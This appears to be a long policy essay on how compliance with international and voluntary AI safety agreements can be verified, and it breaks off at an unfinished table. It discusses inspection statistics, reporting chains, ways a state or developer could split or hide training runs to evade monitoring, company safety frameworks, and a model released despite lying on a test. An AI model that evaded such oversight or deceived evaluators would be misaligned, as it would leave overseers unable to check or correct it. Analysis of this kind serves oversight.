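Suppose one party in twenty cheats, and inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheats but falsely accuse 5 per cent of innocent parties. An accusation then raises the odds of guilt from 1 to 19 to 18 to 19, so an accused party is guilty slightly less than half the time. Governments with different prior views of the accused can also rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same report, and a large agreement will usually include both allies and rivals of the accused.

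O'Neill argues that better monitoring can make each accusation less certain, a point he aimed at Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave no ambiguity. Better monitoring discourages cheating, and when cheating is rare, a suspicious reading is more likely to be a mistake. If an improved system catches 95 per cent of cheats, falsely accuses 4 per cent of the innocent, and deters so well that only one party in a hundred cheats, an accused party is guilty about 19 per cent of the time. Members of an AI agreement might therefore replace a good inspectorate if they judged it by how conclusive its findings were.

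### When only the total is visible

Sometimes nobody can observe the parties separately. Five developers might all promise to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. If attacks then rise, investigators may be able to tell that the attackers used AI, but not whose model they used.

More parties make a breach harder to detect and harder to attribute. Suppose AI models contribute to about 100 attacks in a normal quarter, give or take 10 by chance, and each developer accounts for an equal share. One developer then drops its safeguards, and the number of attacks involving its models doubles. If there are two developers, the total rises to 150, well outside the normal range, but if there are twenty, it rises only to 105, which looks like an ordinary quarter. With two developers, the innocent one also knows that the other was responsible, whereas with three or more it doesn't know which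 of the others was.

Economists know this problem from teamwork. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) describes a team whose members share what they produce together. Border (2004), in notes on the paper also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explains that the members can see the total but not one another's effort. A member who slacks loses only its own share of the missing output, much as in Olson's large groups. No way of dividing the output fixes this, because the shares have to add up to the whole and so can't make every member bear the full loss it causes.

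Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who can keep some of what the team earns. Developers could each leave a deposit with an independent fund, which would keep all the deposits if AI-assisted attacks passed an agreed level. Each developer could then lose its whole deposit through its own carelessness. The developers couldn't credibly run the scheme themselves, because after a bad quarter they would all prefer to return the deposits. The scheme also punishes the innocent along with the guilty, and in a large group even a very careful developer could lose its deposit through bad luck or someone else's breach.

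Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, described a similar problem in cartels. Each firm promises to limit its output but sees only the market price, which may fall because a rival cheated or because customers bought less. In their model, the firms respond to a low price with a temporary price war. This happens even when nobody has cheated, because firms would have a reason to cheat if low prices were always ignored.

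People may be less forgiving than the model predicts. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory test of the theory, found that monitoring was a key factor in sustaining cooperation between sellers, and that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. If AI developers behaved the same way, one unexplained rise in attacks could permanently end their restraint.

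### The chain from company records to an international body

An international body for AI would mostly observe the parties indirectly, unlike the inspectorate discussed so far. It would rely on reports from states, which would rely on their regulators. The regulators would rely on auditors, and the auditors on the company's own records.

An international body detects a breach only if the records show it, the auditor notices it, the regulator takes it up, the state reports it, and the body itself recognises it as a breach. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the body detects 59 per cent of breaches. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it detects only 33 per cent.

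Delays also add up. If each of the five steps takes four weeks, the total is twenty weeks, longer than the average of four months by which open-weight models trail the frontier, according to Epoch AI. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that a system provides information but no warning if it finds a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model.

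The calculation doesn't account for deliberate failures to report a breach. An auditor may depend on the company for its next contract. A regulator that reports a serious breach also reveals that it missed the earlier signs, and a government may want its leading developer to win. The more valuable a breach is to a country, the stronger its government's reason to keep quiet, so the chain of reporting is likely to fail for the breaches that matter most. Scher and Thiergart regard sophisticated, well-resourced states as the main threat to an international AI agreement. Daley notes that the companies and agencies that would carry out much of a state's promise, from laboratories and chip makers to intelligence services, each have their own secrets and incentives.

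A chain of reports is also better at confirming what a company declared than at finding what it left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA checks whether declarations are both correct and complete. An auditor can confirm that a declaration is correct by comparing a data centre's logs with its electricity bills, but has no logs to compare for a second data centre that the company never mentioned.

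Extra levels of authority make a breach harder to detect when each level depends on the one below, but separate routes to the same fact make it easier. Three independent sources that each reveal 30 per cent of breaches will together reveal about 66 per cent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, recommend combining imperfect methods for this reason. Several of their methods, such as satellite images and tips from whistleblowers, don't need the suspected state's approval. For example, an engineer who can write directly to the international body bypasses the auditor, the regulator and the government.

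When a business arrangement crosses borders, every record can be accurate and a breach can still go unseen. Suppose an agreement requires developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A company does 4 × 10²⁵ operations at home, its subsidiary does as many in a second country, and a contractor does as many again on rented chips in a third. If all three feed into one model, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the company should have declared it. But each national regulator sees a run well under the limit, and each can reasonably say that another country was responsible for the whole. Daley calls this a problem of accounting and attribution, and distinguishes it from a secret data centre, which is a problem of detection. The agreement would need rules for adding up connected runs and deciding who answers for them, as well as a way for regulators to compare records, because more inspectors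 at each site wouldn't solve the problem.

### Inspection that reassures can also expose secrets

An obvious response to all these problems is to inspect more closely. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse. In their model, state B could secretly arm itself and state A wants to be sure that it doesn't. B complies with a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

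Here τ is the chance in a given period that monitoring reveals B's attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. *G* is what B gains from success compared with being caught and punished, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the benefit created by the deal, which A can use to reward B for complying. A higher *G* requires a higher τ. Coe and Vaynman also find that the faster and more reliably B can arm, the more closely A has to watch. They call the lowest level of monitoring that deters B the transparency requirement.

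There is also a highest level of monitoring that B can safely accept, because inspectors who look for forbidden weapons may learn where B's permitted forces are weak. Above that level, A would do better by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. This limit is the security requirement, and a deal is possible only if the monitoring A needs does not exceed it. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

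Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which they could count by spying, without admitting inspectors.

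The model leaves out some of the difficulties above, since it has only two states, no false alarms and no cost of inspection. It also assumes that everyone learns immediately when B has succeeded in arming, whereas a developer could finish a powerful AI system and use it in secret. An AI agreement might therefore need closer monitoring than the model implies. More members also mean more people who might leak inspection reports. If each of twenty members with access to the reports had a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about a third.

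The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how much mixing civilian and military uses affects cooperation on arms. Daley uses their work to compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI data centres in between. They are big and use a lot of power, but one cluster of chips may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. An inspector who checks the size of a training run there could also learn how a laboratory organises its work, or how fast a country could gather computing power in a crisis.

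Daley's main claim is that in AI, progress on one verification problem can make another worse. Better software for analysing inspection data finds more breaches, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data, including data that a rival stored years earlier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had argued more generally that technology which improves monitoring doesn't always make arms control easier, because the same information can bring a military advantage. According to Daley, an inspected state that fears for its secrets may hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the agreement at home can then use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and brings back the original fear.

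His historical example is the test-ban negotiation of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but measurement could not settle how many inspections were enough, because that depended on how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

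Daley argues for this cycle without a model or data, so it is hard to say how strong the cycle would be. It also depends, as he says, on neither side expecting a temporary lead to become permanent. A leader that expected to stay ahead permanently would have no reason to accept monitoring, however well the monitoring protected secrets.

### Checks that reveal less

The trade-off would be milder if an inspector could learn only whether a party complied. There is a precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for which experts built a detector that told types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off, with little disruption to the site. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which describes the detector, adds that AI has no comparable measurement for spotting harmful outcomes before they happen. Computing power is easier to measure.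 AI chips could keep a tamper-proof record of their use and produce a cryptographic proof that a training run stayed below the limit, without revealing the code, the data or the exact size of the run.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such a proof would make detection more likely without giving the inspecting side an advantage, so states could accept more monitoring. How far this works in practice is uncertain. Daley reports that recent research has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says this doesn't show that an entire inspection system could withstand a hostile state. Even a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal how often a laboratory starts a new experiment. Wasil and colleagues say that hardware-based methods may need further development, and that nobody has yet established how well some of them work in the real world.

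Privacy-preserving proofs also cover only the chips that produce them. A state could submit valid proofs for every declared data centre while training a forbidden model on older or smuggled chips elsewhere. The other parties would still need to look for undeclared sites to rule that out, and some of the places they would most want to search might be military bases.

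## Have AI developers kept the promises they made voluntarily?

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept the best-known voluntary promises about AI. In July 2023 it announced that seven companies had accepted eight commitments, and nine more companies signed over the following year. They promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard their models' weights against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and pictures, publish what their models can and can't do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

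### What sixteen companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether the sixteen companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their wording, and looked for evidence on each company. They counted only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

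The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 45 per cent. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The kind of company may matter more than the date of signing. Six of the first seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work on advanced AI, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, no better than several companies that signed later.

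Results also varied greatly from one promise to another.

| What the companies promised | Companies with published evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
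| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Of all the commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to protect their most valuable models, so many of the eleven zeros probably reflect security work that wasn't published. Other zeros may be due to the promise not suiting the company, since some signatories mostly use models that other firms develop. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three indicators on weight security,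 so some disclosure is evidently possible.

High scores can mislead as well. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but many companies earned full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average of 53 per cent could therefore overstate or understate how many promises the companies kept.

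It isn't clear which models the promises covered. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so a company that never built one would have promised nothing about its own models. The September text applied instead to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

### A document with a deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are easier to check. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become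 intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, found that most of the sixteen companies had fallen short when the deadline passed. Four more companies had joined by then or did so soon afterwards. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty had published a framework by March 2025, though xAI's was still a draft. METR still counted twelve in December.

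According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, nearly sixteen months after the deadline. This is a clearer failure than any in the White House study, because the companies promised to publish a framework and anyone can see that they didn't.

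A published framework may not contain everything the company promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's had none of these. The Seoul text lets companies base thresholds on something other than capability, so a framework without capability thresholds isn't automatically a breach. But the text offers no alternative to the promise to stop in an extreme case.

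DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they could not have broken them. Both signed a Chinese set of commitments in December 2024, along with fifteen other companies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that these signatories promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but has not disclosed the evaluations. So a company that publishes no evaluations may still be doing some of the testing it promised.

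### Promises too vague to break

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what the twelve frameworks commit companies to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Most of the researchers were at the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

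Those marks are low, but the test is demanding because nuclear engineers and airlines have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison may be with what AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had committed to on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

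The wording was often vague. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development.

A company that says it "may consider" a pause can release a dangerous model without pausing and still claim it kept its word, since it may have considered one. By O'Neill's rule, the release is not evidence of a breach, because the company could have released the model whether or not it considered a pause. If a company had promised never to release a model that fails a named test, releasing one that failed would be close to proof of a breach.

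Vague wording therefore suits a free rider better than an open breach. The company gets whatever credit comes from having a safety framework, and inspectors can't catch it in a breach, however often they visit. Honest companies also have a reason to be vague, since they are writing about models that don't exist yet, and Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is being vague for that reason or to avoid its commitments.

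The study measures what the companies wrote down, and a company may behave more or less carefully than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments seemed to have weakened between versions without a clear explanation. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach, but they promised to publish their reasons.

### Four disputed cases

Some frameworks are specific enough for people to dispute whether companies have followed them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four disputes that The Midas Project has followed. She is a critic of the companies, and their replies below come from her account.

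xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. The August version barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. As Gallagher describes the rule, it had no exception for coding models, and she argues that loss of control is a greater concern in models that carry out tasks on their own. Of the four cases this one looks most like a plain breach, and it came to light because xAI had published both a number and a test.

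OpenAI and its critics disagree about what a sentence in its safety framework requires. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) for any such model. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied to critics that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. The outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

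In Google's case, a document was missing. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said that it had carried out additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders could not confirm that from what it had published.

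Shortly before a California law began to require developers to publish a framework and follow it, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose. Its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher considers the compliance document much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them, and does not report a reply from Anthropic. Anthropic broke no promise by publishing a second document, but its more detailed promises were left without legal force. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds.

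The number of such disputes is a poor basis for ranking companies. All four companies had published safety frameworks, and OpenAI's critics relied on an admission in its own report. Mistral never wrote a framework, so it can't be accused of violating one. If critics and journalists punish only the breaches they can see, a company may do better by disclosing less.

### Grading companies as a whole

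The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, tries to reduce this problem by also grading companies on what they fail to disclose. The July 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. FLI collected public documents and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. They judged against fixed standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the areas.

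Out of a possible 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1, and three of them, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. The experts found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its own staff had been using it widely.

The index also records how far companies have implemented their Seoul frameworks. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of their measures, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on it two years after the summit. The entry for Anthropic is based on the company's own survey answer, and FLI says it can't independently verify companies' claims.

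A low grade doesn't necessarily mean a broken promise, because some indicators cover things that most of the companies never promised, such as endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes several researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta and others published theirs while releasing open models.

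### Did the low scorers free-ride?

All these studies find a few companies doing much more than the rest. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) blamed the lack of a common legal minimum, which let some companies adopt stronger controls while others neglected basic ones. Free-riding could produce this pattern, but so could large companies having more staff to write documents, or low scorers building less dangerous products. Several companies near the bottom of the White House study, such as Adobe and Palantir, are not frontier developers.

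To show free-riding, a study would have to find that the low scorers gained from what the high scorers did, and that the high scorers gave something up to do it. None of these studies measured either. They give no figures for the cost of a safety team, the customers lost during a delay, or the accidents that one company's testing prevented at another.

Reputation is the easiest gain to identify. Twenty companies are on the Seoul list, and a customer or minister who sees it can't tell from it which ones followed through. Even FLI's experts gave Mistral and Z.ai slightly higher marks on safety frameworks for having signed commitments, although neither had published a framework. If the careful signatories make the list respectable, the others share in that respect just by signing.

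Firms may also gain information about threats. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, attacks and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only members, so outsiders can't simply free-ride on it, but a member could still receive information without sharing any. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared information successfully, but according to FLI it didn't say which firms had shared what.

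It is just as hard to tell whether companies did anything they wouldn't have done anyway. All sixteen White House signatories reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. This contrast fits the idea that companies mostly kept the promises that were good for business. The weight-security scores don't fit it, because companies have good commercial reasons to protect their weights but disclosed almost nothing about doing so. A study of published documents can't distinguish what companies did from what they chose to disclose.

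Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment six months after signing, partly to show what they changed because they signed. A stronger test would compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, before and after signing. Neither reports of this kind nor such a comparison exist for the White House or Seoul commitments.

The timing of the frameworks is some evidence that a promise made a difference. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By March 2025, just after the Seoul deadline, there were twelve. That is a large increase even if the first comparison missed one or two, and the count was still twelve in December. European rules then in preparation gave companies another reason to write a framework, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase, but it probably led several companies to publish one earlier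 than they otherwise would have.

Companies have sometimes held back products, which is a greater sacrifice than writing a document. According to FLI, developers judged some models of early 2026 too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic released a successor with safeguards to the public in June. Restricting Mythos had a commercial cost for Anthropic, while rivals and software users stood to benefit. But Anthropic also had its own reasons to avoid being the company behind a wave of cyberattacks, so we can't tell from this case how much of the restraint was due to a promise.

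## What happens to a developer's promise when its rivals are not bound by it?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training a model that it couldn't adequately protect. Much of that commitment now depends on what Anthropic's competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have clauses about competitors, and small differences in wording determine whether a company that knows little about its rivals still has to hold back.

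### What the policies say about rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version of May 2025, set capability thresholds and required stronger safeguards for any model that crossed one. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed the stronger security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it had met that standard. If it couldn't contain the risks of a model already on sale, it would withdraw the model. A footnote allowed an exception if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because it would be adding little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception dates from at least October 2024, since the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes it from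 that month's version.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the general duty to pause with promises for particular competitive situations. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which then meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Must it delay a highly capable model? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
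| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| One rival is close and careless | No |
| One rival is close, and evidence about its safeguards is weak | No |

Anthropic wrote out only the two cases in which it must delay. It can be inferred that no delay is required in the other two, because they meet neither condition. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though that effort would not necessarily include a delay.

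Other duties in version 3.0 apply regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, keep up its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and pay for a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose the same risks, it must compare itself with those companies in the report. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Most of these duties require Anthropic to explain its decisions, and it could fulfil all of them without ever stopping development.

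The July 2026 version adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This creates no new duty, since Anthropic was always free to pause, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out when it first made the clarification in April.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they make ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

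The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. As worded, that condition could apply to every measure in the document.

The two companies with detailed clauses put the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it has good evidence that a rival is careless. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has good evidence that its rivals are either far behind or careful. If neither company can learn anything about its rivals, only OpenAI is bound. Anthropic's earlier footnote worked more like OpenAI's clause, though it set no minimum level for the lowered safeguards.

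### Anthropic's reasons, and the objections

Anthropic calls the change a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

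How far this argument holds depends on the kind of risk. If a careless rival sells a model that helps amateurs build a weapon, a second company does little to protect the public by withholding the same help. But each developer also risks losing control of its own model or having its weights stolen, and those risks add up across companies. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27 per cent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2 per cent and the others don't change theirs, the total falls to about 21 per cent, a reduction of nearly a quarter.

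Critics also complained that Anthropic had seemed to promise more. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own view of the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if others did not follow. He concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a commitment to pause even if others did not, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Commenters on the post disagreed about what earlier writing on such policies had implied. One passage said that developers would delay "if needed", and a commenter found it odd to take this to mean that they would delay only if other groups did too.

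Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had to pause if it reached a capability level before it had the matching safeguards. Anthropic itself decided whether it had reached one, so it had an incentive to conclude that it had not. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. That conclusion may well have been correct, but outsiders could not easily check it. Version 3.0 weakens this incentive but creates another, to decide that its evidence about rivals falls short of "strong", because Anthropic then has more freedom.

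Amodei gives a reason for acting first. He says he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. If practices spread this way, a unilateral promise can change what rivals do, which Kaplan's remark seems to leave out. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this effect real but doubts that it justifies Anthropic's strategy, because Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, also pushes others to race towards superintelligence.

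### "We will if they will"

In an assurance game, the only obstacle to mutual restraint is each developer's fear of holding back alone, and a conditional promise removes that fear. But if two developers each say "I'll delay if you delay", they keep their promises whether both delay or both release. They still need an event that starts both delays at once, such as a date or a test result they both accept.

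No such event exists now. Anthropic has revised its own definition of a highly capable model twice since February. Under the July 2026 version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI defines its highest level for cyber capability, "Critical", quite differently, by whether a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-defended targets with little human help.

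OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, proposes common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI decided to publish its own progress on this measure even though the information is commercially sensitive. Perplexity scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text, and later training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

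The parties also have to know what the others are doing. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Under a rule like Anthropic's second case, this ignorance can release companies from their promises even when all of them are behaving well. Suppose four developers are all careful, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about any one rival. If each investigates the other three separately, all twelve investigations have to succeed before all four know enough to be bound, and the chance of that is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. If each developer instead has an 80 per cent chance of publishing proof that satisfies all three rivals, only four attempts have to succeed, and the chance rises to 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent.

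A rule like OpenAI's holds up better in the same situation. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly "confirming" that any given rival is careless, all four stay bound about 78 per cent of the time. The drawback is that a careful company stays bound while a careless rival goes undetected.

A developer that wrongly believes its rival has weakened its safeguards can also cause the rival to weaken them. Say two developers both keep their safeguards at level 8, and A mistakenly concludes that B has dropped to 4. If A then drops to 4, B will correctly observe that A has become careless and may drop too. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would limit the decline. A could go down only to 5, and B, responding under the same rule, only to 6. Once A saw that B was at 6, it would have to return to a level above 6. The requirement to share supporting information might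 expose A's mistake even sooner.

When a developer's promise depends on its rivals doing the same, the condition becomes harder to satisfy with each rival it covers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says that Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "never has to be kept". That goes a bit far, because legislators and rivals can learn from such a pledge what the company would accept.

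### Pledges with a penalty attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models what happens if developers can choose whether to promise anything. Developers race towards a large prize and, as in the race game described earlier, choose in each round between safe work and faster, cheaper work that may end in a disaster. They tend to copy strategies that have been earning more.

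Without rules, safe work spreads among developers when disaster is very likely. When disaster is unlikely, cutting corners spreads, and developers are collectively better off because the benefits of the technology arrive sooner. Between these extremes, cutting corners spreads even though all developers would do better by working safely. Punishing every unsafe developer helps in this middle range, but it also suppresses useful risk-taking when disaster is unlikely.

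Han and co-authors therefore let developers choose before the race whether to commit to safety, and had either the other developers or an institution punish only those who committed and then cut corners. This produced good collective results across the levels of risk they studied. Developers could decline to commit when the risk was low, while the threat of punishment gave those who did commit a reason to keep their word when the risk was serious.

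The result depends on the penalty for breaking a promise, which today's safety frameworks mostly lack. Anthropic can change its policy if its board approves and it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. A company that weakens its promise this way has not broken it, and the model does not include such changes partway through a race. The model also assumes that somebody notices breaches. "Better off" refers to the developers, so a level of risk that suits them may still be too high for everyone else.

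### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held work back in 2026, without any public agreement that rivals would do the same.

| When | What the company held back | What came before |
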